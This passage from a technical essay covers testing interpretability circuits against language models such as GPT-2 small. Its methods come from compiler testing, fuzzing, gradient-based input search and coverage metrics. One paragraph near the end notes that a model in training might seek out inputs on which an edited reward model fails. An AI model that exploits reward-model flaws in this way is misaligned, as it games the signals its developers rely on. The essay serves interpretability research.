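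Once the difference is known, the researcher can either exclude strings nested more than four deep from the domain or predict that the network rejects them. The first option removes 41 per cent of the well-nested strings of length 20 from the claim. The second keeps all 1,048,576 strings of length 20 in the domain, and the revised hypothesis is right about every one.

### A ladder for prompts

A tester can arrange English prompts in levels, even though English has no grammar as convenient as the one for brackets. This scheme adapts McKeeman's levels and takes most of the individual levels from existing circuit studies.

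| Rung | Prompts | A claim they could test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random tokens | A head attends to the previous token, whatever it is |
| 2 | Random tokens with a planted pattern | The network continues a sequence that it has seen before |
| 3 | One template with random words in its slots | The IOI account, for one wording |
| 4 | Several templates that pose the same problem | The IOI account, for different wordings |
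| 5 | Sentences with a different structure, such as a third name | How far the account extends |
| 6 | Natural text that meets the definition of the domain | What the network does in ordinary use |

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses several of these rungs. To study induction, it repeats a sequence of random tokens once and measures how well the network predicts the second copy. For IOI, it fills a template with single-token names, places and objects, and it uses Wikipedia text for calibration. *MechRL* uses rung 4, with four versions of the IOI sentence that differ in the surrounding frame, the opening, the connecting word or the scenario.

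For compilers, the higher levels are nearly always more useful. For prompts, the best rung depends on the claim. Random tokens are well inside the domain of a claim about copying, and the network can't use meaning to guess the next one. The IOI account applies only from rung 3 up.

Ablated circuits are hard to test on natural text because researchers usually take the replacement activations from sentences with the same layout, and a sentence from Wikipedia has no ready-made match. Programs and coded descriptions don't need a matching sentence, so researchers can test them on more natural inputs than they can use with circuits.

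### What happens when the templates widen

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) reported an early test of the IOI circuit beyond its original templates. They added short sentences that mention the indirect object again, as in "John and Mary went to the shop. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". Both names now occur twice, so the algorithm in the written account discards both and has no name left to output. They tested 200 prompts of each type.

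| Prompts | GPT-2 small's average logit difference | Circuit's average logit difference | Circuit divided by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Indirect object mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Indirect object mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

When the indirect object occurred twice, GPT-2 small still scored the right name higher than the wrong one about 89 per cent of the time, but by a smaller margin than when it occurred once. The circuit's margin was larger than the network's. The written account, the circuit and the network are therefore three different functions, although they are hard to tell apart on ordinary IOI sentences.

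The circuit did well because researchers run it with every path outside it ablated. It includes paths to the duplicate-token heads from the second "John" but not from the second "Mary", because "Mary" never occurred twice in the original sentences. The heads can therefore signal only that John is repeated, which happens to lead to the right answer. One of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full network, but in the circuit it gives the second "John" more than twice as much.

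Nainani and colleagues then restored the missing paths. Adding 10 edges brought the ratio to 0.77 for prompts with two mentions, and adding 20 brought it to 0.78 for prompts with three. The team concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, because all 26 heads stayed the same. That is fair for the heads, but the circuit as first published does not match the network on either kind of prompt.

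Judged by the original templates, these prompts lie outside the domain, but they exposed a flaw that ordinary IOI sentences could not have shown. This is a good reason to run some tests just beyond the domain, as McKeeman's team did with altered programs, and to report them separately.

Later work suggests that circuits often fail to transfer to a neighbouring template. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* built 32 variants of four tasks by changing the complexity, the syntax or the kind of words. It found a circuit for each variant and ran it on the others. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. For IOI, the corresponding counts were 3, 14 and 4.

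In another task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks for the contents of one box. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Finding the circuit on a mixture of templates doesn't solve the problem. When *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* mixed addition problems with the box questions, it got a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. Most of the combined circuit's edges came from the circuits for the two tasks, so its high scores did not mean that the network had one mechanism for both. A tester with a varied generator should therefore report results for each template as well as the total.

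Other researchers have compared the circuits themselves. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits* traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt, across 15 wordings and both name orders, and found that the circuits cluster by prompt format. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found two groups of subject–verb agreement templates whose circuits in GPT-2 small shared almost no edges. It argues that finding a circuit for the whole task may be impossible because nobody can list all the templates.

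### Different edges, same computation

However, a difference in edges is weak evidence of a difference in mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task and format fixed and changed only how common the tokens were. In the main task, the model had to copy the next token of a random sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. They drew tokens from four frequency bands, sampled a fifth set according to natural frequency, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models.

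In every model, circuits from the same band shared more edges than circuits from different bands, which made them look specialised, but the gap was small and the extraction was noisy. In the largest model, the average overlap was 38.5 per cent for two circuits from the same band and 36.6 per cent for two from different bands.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then found that edges that appeared under only one condition improved accuracy on the other conditions 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the condition where they appeared. In all but the smallest model, the edges found under at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

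To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the prompt's first token. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to use a memorised table. This time, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

The comparisons of edges between templates are hard to interpret because some of the differences may come from the extraction. The results from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* are stronger because it came closer to a differential test by running each circuit on the other variant's inputs and allowing for noise in the scores.

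Token frequency still matters when choosing test inputs. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on common tokens were 71.7 per cent accurate on rarer ones, while circuits found on rarer tokens were 92.1 per cent accurate on common ones. A generator that used only common tokens would have missed that weakness. On subject–verb agreement, the gap reversed in four of the five models. Because its direction isn't predictable, the safest choice is to draw tokens from the whole frequency range.

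### Changing only what should not matter

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed a property that an account of copying doesn't mention. Software testers use the same idea in metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between the outputs for related inputs. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that the program returns the same value for 1.3 and π − 1.3.

Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, applied this approach to compilers. Two programs P and Q are equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if

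P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I.

Le and colleagues test a compiler with pairs of programs that give the same results on a set of inputs I but may differ on all other inputs. To make a pair, they run a program on I, record which lines it executes, and delete some of the other lines at random. The shortened program must still give the same results on I. They compile both versions with the same compiler, so they don't need a second one to compare against, and any difference in the results on I is a compiler bug.

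The compiler has to translate the program without information about which lines will run, so deleting lines that never run still changes how it compiles the rest. One program in GCC's test collection had a function with ten checks, each of which would stop the program if it failed. None failed, so Le and colleagues could delete the code that stops the program from five of them. The function was then short enough for another compiler, Clang, to copy it into the place that called it, which exposed a conflict between two later optimisations.

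The method exposed 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM in 11 months. *Finding compiler bugs via live code mutation* (Sun, Le and Su, 2016) extended it to lines that do run. UC Davis' *EMI project* lists 1,602 bugs in the two compilers, of which developers have fixed 1,007.

A tester can change only the parts of the input that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. The written account of indirect object identification (IOI) depends on the names and doesn't mention the object given. The templates in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* have separate slots for places and objects, so a tester can replace "drink" with "book" or "ring" and hold everything else fixed. The account predicts that the answer will stay the same, so if GPT-2 small's answer changes, the account is incomplete.

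Suppose the network's logit difference between the two names is 3.9 with "drink", 3.7 with "book" and 1.2 with "ring". The same name has the higher logit in all three sentences, so a claim about which name the network predicts passes. A claim to explain the size of the difference fails, because changing "drink" to "ring" lowers it by 2.7 logits and the claimed mechanism doesn't account for that.

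The same approach works for changes to a part that the hypothesis does use. Replacing both occurrences of "John" with "Peter" should leave "Mary" as the answer, and swapping "John" and "Mary" throughout should change the answer from "Mary" to "John". The generator must change nothing else. New words should have the same number of tokens as the old ones so that later words keep their positions, and place names should not also be personal names, because a place called "Jordan" might add a third name.

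These tests run only the unmodified network, so they can't produce the false alarms that ablation causes. The idea of using them here is inferred from compiler testing, but existing results already contain some of the comparisons. The copying account does not include token frequency, and the four larger Pythia models were at least 92.9 per cent accurate in all four frequency bands. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 67.0 per cent in the band with the most common tokens to 30.1 per cent in the band with the rarest, so the account omits something that affects that model's accuracy.

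The order of the names is another property missing from the IOI account. Nainani and colleagues found that when both names were repeated, GPT-2 small did better if the indirect object came first. They traced part of this advantage to a previous-token head that attends mainly to whichever name appears first.

A network can pass these tests and still use a different mechanism from the one claimed. For example, a network that always answered "Mary" would pass every test that changes the object and fail only when the names are exchanged. The tests also don't involve the circuit, so they can't show whether the circuit leaves out a head. They are most useful as an easy first check on the written account, before anyone has built a runnable version of it.

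## Searching for the inputs on which circuit and model differ most

A random generator doesn't use the results of earlier tests to choose new inputs. If a circuit fails on one kind of sentence in a thousand, nearly every test will pass and the average will look good. Circuit researchers have dealt with this by drawing a very large sample and studying the worst cases in it. Software testers use each result to choose the next input. They have also done this with pairs of neural networks, though apparently not yet with a language model and its circuit.

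### The worst pairs in a million

The closest precedent is a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, which aimed to judge circuits by their worst cases. They tested the IOI circuit, the greater-than circuit (which completes a span of years with a later year) and the Docstring circuit. For each circuit, they drew 1,000 inputs and 1,000 patch inputs at random and measured the KL divergence between the network's and the circuit's outputs on all one million pairs.

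| Circuit | Mean (nats) | Standard deviation | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 1.70 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 1.45 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 1.04 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Each sentence appears in 1,000 pairs, so a million pairs carry much less information than a million independent tests. The researchers count the pairs as only 1,000 independent tests when they calculate how much to trust the high percentiles.

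The worst IOI pair looks harmless. The input is "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", and in the patch sentence Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives someone a drink. These are the three highest logits on each side:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Tiffany (19.60) | the (14.24) | Sean (13.91) |
| IOI circuit | them (17.16) | the (16.74) | Daniel (15.45) |

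GPT-2 small gives "Tiffany" a lead of 5.36 logits over "the", which makes it about 210 times as likely. The circuit must give "Tiffany" a probability of less than one in a million to produce a divergence this large. The circuit's third-ranked prediction, "Daniel", occurs only in the patch sentence.

Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, although the generator chose evenly among eight objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. The ten pairs alone are weak evidence, because four reuse one sentence, in which Justin gives Erica a kiss. But when the researchers grouped all million pairs by object, the circuit again did especially badly on the worst pairs for "kiss" and "necklace", and also on those for some less romantic combinations of object and place. They did not look for the components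 responsible.

Gender is another possible explanation. In all ten pairs a man gives something to a woman, while the patch sentence contains only men's names. A tester could separate the two explanations by changing the names but keeping the kiss.

For the Docstring circuit, the largest differences seem to come from the patch input. Seven of the ten worst pairs use the same patch input, a function called "image" with "file" among its arguments. In all seven, the circuit's top answer is "file", which doesn't appear in the test input. Some component outside the circuit must therefore strongly influence the answer, at least for some inputs.

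The greater-than circuit does better. Its worst cases mostly pair a late year with an early patch year, and even there its top answer matches the network's. If the network spread its probability evenly over the valid answers, such pairs should be the worst. There are five valid endings after 1694 (95 to 99) and 98 after a year ending in 01, which would give a divergence of ln(98/5), or about 3.0 nats. The actual maximum is 5.31 nats, so an even spread would explain which pairs are worst but not how large their divergence is.

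### Were the patch inputs fair?

These tests are harder to pass than the ones the circuits originally passed. In the earlier IOI tests, the patch sentence had the same place and object as the input and differed only in the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any patch with any input, so a sentence about a basketball at a house could be paired with one about a drink in a garden.

They defend this by arguing that the written account of the IOI circuit depends only on the names. If that account is complete, replacing the place and object should do no harm. The patch sentences also follow the same template as the inputs, and the information they remove isn't needed for the task.

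The researchers then ran another million pairs for each task with the original matching rules.

| Circuit, matched patches | Mean (nats) | Standard deviation | Maximum | Maximum, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 0.53 | 8.83 | 15.47 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 0.93 | 9.97 | 9.19 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 8.47 |

The objection holds for the averages. The IOI mean drops by almost 90%, so most of the original 5.15 nats had little to do with how the circuit handles names. (Some of the drop may come from wording, since the worst sentences use "went to" in the first test and "had a lot of fun at" in the second.) But the extreme failures remain. The figure of 15.47 standard deviations is inflated because the spread shrank along with the mean, but 8.83 nats is still a very large disagreement.

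The matched failures are also stronger evidence against the IOI account. With mixed patches, the circuit's usual wrong prediction was "them", which could be a side effect of a strange patch. With matched patches, its top prediction in all ten listed cases is the repeated name, which the circuit is supposed to suppress. In one case, Jacob gives a necklace to Stephen. GPT-2 small predicts "Stephen", while the circuit predicts "Jacob" by more than six logits over its next choice.

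Kisses and necklaces appear in seven of these ten cases, this time in seven different sentences, which strengthens the romantic explanation. The gender pattern disappears. Four of the ten patch sentences happen to contain a name from the test sentence, which a stricter generator would prevent.

Matching also uncovers a small flaw in the greater-than circuit. In six of its ten worst cases, the starting year is 1520, and the network's top three endings are 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 22 and 23 in some order. All of these are valid, but the network seems to rank round numbers higher, and the circuit doesn't reproduce that. A tester who looked only at the largest divergences would have missed this flaw, because the divergence in these cases is at most 0.60 nats. In the mixed test, the top answers agreed even at a divergence of 5.31 nats.

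### Keeping the promising inputs

A sample of this kind contains only what the generator can produce. The IOI generator had eight objects, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expect worse results with others, for example if Mary has secret plans to give someone an atomic bomb. A guided search starts from inputs like these and looks for ones on which the circuit and model differ more.

The best-known example in software is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a fuzzer that Michał Zalewski released in 2013. It keeps a queue of saved inputs, called seeds, and repeats four steps:

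1. Take a seed from the queue.
2. Change it at random, for instance by flipping a few bits or joining it to part of another seed.
3. Run the program and record which branches of the code it takes.
4. Add the changed input to the queue if it reaches something new, and report it if the program crashes.

A fuzzer can find rare inputs much faster if it saves partial successes. Suppose a program crashes on one particular four-byte value and checks the bytes one at a time. A random value has one chance in 4.3 billion of being right. A fuzzer that saves each input with one more correct byte needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly 1,000 in all, if it always changes the first byte that is still wrong.

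Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, adapted this method to neural networks. A network runs the same code on nearly every input, so their fuzzer saved an input when its activations were far from those of any earlier one. One test compared an image classifier with a quantised copy, which stored the same numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two agreed on all 10,000 images of handwritten digits in the standard test set. The fuzzer then made changes to images from that set, with a limit on how far any pixel could change, and found a disagreement for 70 per cent of the images tried. Random changes found none in the same number of attempts.

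A quantised copy of a network, like a good circuit, should behave almost exactly as the original does. But a copy that agreed with the original on all 10,000 ordinary inputs could still disagree with it on slightly altered ones.

*DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses a more direct guide. Two nearly identical classifiers can disagree only where a small change alters the answer, so it searches for images on which the top two logits are almost equal. It makes 1,000 noisy versions of an image, favours those with the smallest gap between the top two logits, mixes their pixels, adds random changes and repeats until the two networks disagree. The paper compares it with TensorFuzz and the gradient method DeepXplore, allowing two minutes for each of 100 starting images.

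| Network compared with its 16-bit copy | DiffChaser | DeepXplore | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (digits) | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| LeNet-5 (digits) | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| ResNet-20 (photographs) | 100% | 21% | 40% |

TensorFuzz does much worse here than in Odena and Goodfellow's test, though the networks and time limits were different. The choice of search method matters, so a tester who finds no disagreement should report which method they used. Tian (2021) tested a later tool, DFLARE, on 21 compressed image classifiers and reports that it needed less than 2 per cent as many queries as an earlier method to find each disagreement.

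DiffChaser's search for near ties would be a poor choice for circuits, however. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) confirms that networks and their quantised copies tend to disagree where the top two probabilities are close. For a circuit, these near ties are the least informative failures, and the worst IOI failures were not near ties. In one, GPT-2 small gave "Tiffany" a lead of more than five logits, so DiffChaser's search would have moved away from that sentence. Searching for a high KL divergence would suit circuits better.

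### Following the gradient

Changing inputs at random ignores something that testers of ordinary programs seldom have. A network's output varies smoothly with its input, so calculus gives the direction in which to change each pixel. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, used this to drive networks apart. They start with an image that several networks all assign to the same class c, pick one network j at random, and increase

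Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ × Fⱼ(x)[c],

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, the sum runs over every network except j, and λ sets how strongly to push j away from the others. Suppose two networks both give "car" a probability of 0.9. With λ = 1 the objective is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. If a few small changes to the image bring the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.3, it rises to 0.5, and the second network probably now gives a different answer. (The full method also rewards inputs that activate unused neurons.)

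Pei and colleagues allow only realistic changes to the inputs. For photographs, the search can lighten or darken the whole picture, or cover parts of it as dirt on a lens would. For Android apps, it can add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components but not remove any, so that the app still works. Using 2,000 starting inputs for each of 15 networks, they found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network.

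The search gets harder as the networks become more alike. Pei and colleagues trained variants of a small digit classifier and counted the steps needed to find an input that a variant and the original classified differently. The search took 19 steps on average when the variant had four extra filters per layer, and 70 when it had one. When the training sets differed by a single image out of 60,000, they found no such input in 1,000 steps. A very good circuit could be equally hard to fault, even if it were still wrong on some inputs.

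For a circuit, the natural objective is the divergence that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured, D(M(x)‖C(x, x′)). The tester would increase it by changing the input x, the patch input x′ or both. The tester could also search over the ablation values. Li and Janson choose these to make the circuit and network agree as closely as possible, whereas the tester would choose them to maximize disagreement. But with no limit on the values, almost any circuit would fail, because absurd activations would swamp whatever the circuit computes. Searching over patch inputs avoids this, since every value then comes from a real run of the network.

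### Why words are harder than pixels

Tokens are discrete, so text can't change by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. The network turns each token into a vector, and the gradient shows which small change to that vector would increase the divergence, but the resulting vector almost never belongs to an actual token.

*AutoPrompt* (2020) describes a common way around this. If e is the vector of the current token, e′ the vector of a possible replacement and g the gradient, the swap should change the objective by about

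(e′ − e) · g.

The formula assumes that the objective changes linearly between the two tokens, an approximation that is unreliable over such a large distance. The method therefore uses the formula only to shortlist candidates, then runs the model on each one and keeps the best. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a widely used related method that shortlists candidates for every position in the prompt.

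The shortlist saves a lot of work. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a 14-token sentence has around 700,000 possible single-token changes. In a circuit test, each change would require one run of the network and one of the circuit.

A tester who stays within the IOI templates may not need gradients. With eight objects, trying every one is easy. An AFL-style search could start from the worst pairs in a random sample, change one name, place or object at a time in either sentence, and save any pair with a higher divergence. The random edits in TensorFuzz, which add, delete or replace single characters, would mostly produce misspellings.

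### What has been tried on circuits

As of December 2026, no published work appears to optimise prompts or patch inputs to make a language model and its circuit disagree. Later papers cite the 2024 results as a warning against averages. Zhang and colleagues, for example, cite them, but their own search was for missing components to add to the circuit, using errors that GPT-2 small makes on ordinary prompts.

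The closest work is on image classifiers. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier, a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a region. They join a network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a tolerance δ anywhere within a small distance of a given image. In a second version, the patch input varies over a region while the test image stays fixed. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, which fuzzing cannot do.

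Hadad and colleagues compared circuits built with this check against circuits tested only on samples. The table shows the share of circuits that stayed within the tolerance throughout the region around the input.

| Dataset | Circuits tested on samples | Circuits built with the verifier | Average time, samples | Average time, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5% | 100% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
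| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 100% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The verified circuits were only slightly larger, so the sampled ones had failed because they lacked a few components. When the patch varied instead, between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed. Verifiers can't yet handle the largest networks, and a small region around an image has no obvious equivalent for a sentence.

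Language models could also write the test inputs. A tester might show one the ten prompts on which circuit and model differ most, ask for fifty similar ones, run them all and repeat with the new top ten. This would produce fluent sentences and could mention objects and situations that no template includes. A separate check would still have to confirm that each sentence falls within the claim's domain.

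Researchers have so far used language models to work out what a circuit's components do, rather than to find inputs on which the whole circuit and the network disagree. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), agents examine a component of a known circuit, guess what it does, and write and run code to test the guess. On 84 small circuits, the best agent put 79 per cent of components in the right category. The guesses were usually reasonable, and most failures came from incomplete test plans or code that didn't run. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a similar agent, which proposes three to five hypotheses at a time and chooses the next experiments. Agents like these could probably try to find inputs that cause disagreement too, and the oracle would automatically catch their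 bad guesses.

### Should unnatural inputs count?

A search that can use any token will probably return gibberish. Odena and Goodfellow kept their altered images close to real ones because they thought it "less interesting" when two networks disagree about garbage with no true class. That reason is weaker for circuits, because a circuit is judged against the network's own output, and GPT-2 small gives a definite output even for gibberish.

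Whether an input counts depends on the domain of the claim, which includes random tokens for an account of copying but not for the IOI account. The simplest way to keep the search within that domain is to build the domain check into it, as Pei and colleagues did with their realistic changes. *DiffGAN* (2024) takes a related approach for image classifiers, using a generative network to produce valid and varied disagreements.

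The intended use of the circuit also matters. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso are interested in safety, where something may be looking for inputs on which the circuit and model differ. Their example is a reward model, a network that scores another model's behaviour during training. If researchers edit the reward model based on a circuit, the model in training may find the inputs on which the edit fails, however odd they are. Someone who only wants to know how GPT-2 small handles everyday sentences can reasonably care less about such inputs.

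Even a natural failure found by search doesn't show how common such failures are. In the matched IOI test, the worst pair reached 8.83 nats, but only one pair in a thousand exceeded 3.85. A tester should therefore report search results separately from the failure rate in a random sample.

Two natural sentences can also produce an unnatural test, because resample ablation mixes their activations. The tester can check for this by rerunning each failing sentence with many other patches. If it fails with most of them, the circuit is probably missing something needed for that sentence. If it fails with only one, as may be the case for some of the Docstring failures, the tester should look at the patch first.

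## Measuring what the tests have exercised

A million test sentences from one template may exercise less of a network than a thousand sentences from many templates. Besides counting tests, software engineers therefore use a coverage criterion, which measures how much of a system the tests have exercised. Researchers have been looking for an equivalent for neural networks since 2017, with mixed results.

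### Statements and branches

Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that the tests run. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, is the share of the possible outcomes of the program's decisions that the tests produce. Suppose a program has three statements: check whether x is negative, replace x with −x if it is, and return 1/x. The test x = −2 runs all three statements, so statement coverage is 100 per cent. Branch coverage is 50 per cent, because the check has never come out false. Adding the test x = 5 brings branch coverage to 100 per cent, but neither test reveals that the program fails at x = 0.

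Coverage shows which code is untested, and fuzzers such as AFL use it to select which inputs to keep. There is much weaker evidence that high coverage means a set of tests is good at finding faults, although many engineers treat it as a sign of this.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined five large Java programs. For each program, they drew 1,000 random sets of its own tests at each of several sizes (3, 10, 30, 100 and so on), making 31,000 sets across the five programs. They measured each set's coverage and counted how many small planted faults it caught. They compared the two using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the sets rank in the same order by coverage as by faults caught, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

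Across sets of all sizes, the correlation τ between statement coverage and faults caught was between 0.81 and 0.95. But a larger set of tests usually covers more code and catches more faults. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sets of the same size, the correlation always fell. It fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero for the date library Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage were no more strongly correlated with faults caught. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find under-tested code and not as a target. Few of their sets had very high coverage, so they may have missed a relationship that appears only near 100 per cent.

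Yang and colleagues found a similar problem when testing compilers with Csmith. They expected its random programs to reach code that the compilers' own tests had missed, so they measured the tests' coverage with and without 10,000 of these programs.

| Compiler | Lines, own tests | Lines, with Csmith | Branches, own tests | Branches, with Csmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 75.13% | 75.58% | 46.26% | 47.11% |
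| Clang | 74.54% | 74.69% | 59.22% | 59.48% |

Csmith exposed hundreds of bugs, yet it added less than one percentage point to any of these coverage figures. Yang and colleagues' best guess is that line and branch coverage are too shallow, and that path or value coverage would have shown a larger gain. In one of the bugs they found, GCC simplified comparisons such as (x/c₁) != c₂ after checking whether the constants would cause an overflow, and for some constants the check wrongly reported one. A test with other constants could run the same check without revealing the bug.

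### Counting active neurons

Because a network runs the same code on nearly every input, *DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a unit that outputs a single number, its activation, and a set of tests covers it if the activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one of them:

NC(T, t) = |{ n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T }| / |N|.

T is the set of tests, N is the set of neurons, and out(n, x) is neuron n's activation on input x, scaled between 0 and 1 within its layer. The invented example below has four neurons and two inputs.

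| Neuron | Activation on input 1 | Activation on input 2 | Covered at t = 0.25? | Covered at t = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | No | No |
| Coverage | | | 75% | 50% |

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the choice of threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured the coverage of sets of 100 images on eight networks. The average was 85.6 per cent with a threshold of 0, 22.8 per cent with 0.2 and 1.2 per cent with 0.75. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can cover nearly every neuron, and that a tester can still find unusual behaviour after coverage reaches 100 per cent.

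Finer measures followed, several of them in a collection called DeepGauge. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. K-multisection coverage divides the range of each neuron's activations on the training data into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If the range is 0 to 1 and k is 10, an activation of 0.34 covers the fourth section. Boundary coverage counts activations outside the training range, and strong activation coverage counts only those above it. Top-k coverage counts the neurons that are ever among the k most active in their layer.

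Surprise adequacy measures how far a test input's activation pattern across many neurons lies from the patterns the training data produces. This distance has no upper limit, so it can't be used directly as a percentage. Surprise coverage divides the range between a set lower and upper bound into buckets and reports the percentage of buckets that contain at least one test.

Kim and colleagues mainly criticise a newer measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), which avoids thresholds by measuring how widely activations vary and how they vary together. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, a variance of 100. Adding tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. NLC therefore ignores any input that lowers the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In this example, the score is 62.5 if the tests with 5 and −5 come first, because all four count,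 and 100 if they come last, because they are ignored. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the score varied by up to 10.42 per cent. They argue that a coverage measure should never fall when tests are added, should not depend on their order, and should have a known maximum so that testers can tell when to stop.

### Whether neuron coverage finds errors

Early studies reported that neuron coverage rose when researchers added adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to make a network give a wrong answer. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that this was weak evidence that coverage helps find errors. Adversarial examples exist nearly everywhere in the finely divided space that coverage measures define, while natural examples are sparse. Tests with high coverage may have found errors because the search targeted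 adversarial examples, and coverage may have contributed little.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the weight an attack gave to increasing coverage. They took two standard algorithms for producing adversarial images and added a reward for spreading activity more evenly across a layer's neurons. Using six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car, they generated 2,095 sets of 100 images. They then compared each set's coverage with how often it fooled the network, how natural its images looked, and how evenly the network's outputs were spread across the possible classes.

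Harel-Canada and colleagues measured neuron coverage in 64 combinations of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with fooling the network in only two combinations, both from the same network under the same attack, and a negative correlation in 33. Its correlation with naturalness was strongly positive in one combination and negative in 44, and its correlation with the spread of answers was strongly positive in three and negative in 21. The attacks fooled the network 65 per cent of the time when they were not rewarded for coverage and 35 per cent of the time with the largest reward, though some of this fall may have come from giving the attack two goals. The researchers warn against generating tests to maximise neuron coverage, but they do not claim that it is useless.

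Other results support the same conclusion. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes earlier experiments in which a coverage-guided fuzzer was less effective than a standard gradient attack. Retraining networks on the fuzzer's tests raised their coverage without a matching improvement in quality.

Defenders of coverage have replied that newer measures work better, or that coverage has a different purpose. *NPC* (2022) measures coverage of paths through the neurons that matter to a decision. It reports that this measure correlates strongly with how evenly the network's answers are spread, a property on which plain neuron coverage did badly. Yan and colleagues found that measures based on a network's structure complement measures that aren't, such as surprise adequacy. Kim and colleagues object to judging coverage by adversarial examples, because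 a test set of only strange inputs may reveal many errors while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested, and so should not necessarily score highly.

That last objection is reasonable, but it also limits what a circuit tester can conclude from coverage. If a measure is meant to show how broad the tests are, a high score is no reason to expect that they would have found a disagreement.

### Coverage for language models

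*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven measures on transformer language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. The researchers started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each, one that changed the model's answer and one that didn't. In a question about medicine, for example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" didn't change the answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it.

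Adding the copies that caused errors raised coverage under nearly every measure. In Llama-2, boundary coverage rose from 45.0 to at least 61.6 per cent. But adding the harmless copies had almost the same effect. Across the decoder-only models (the type that includes GPT-2 and Llama), they raised boundary coverage by 21.6 points on average, compared with 22.1 for the copies that caused errors. Over all the measures, the average difference was about 0.3 points. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 distinguished the two kinds of copies better, rising by 4.1 points with those that caused errors and 1.9 with the harmless ones. Using coverage to guide the generation of new tests increased the number of errors found by a few per cent.

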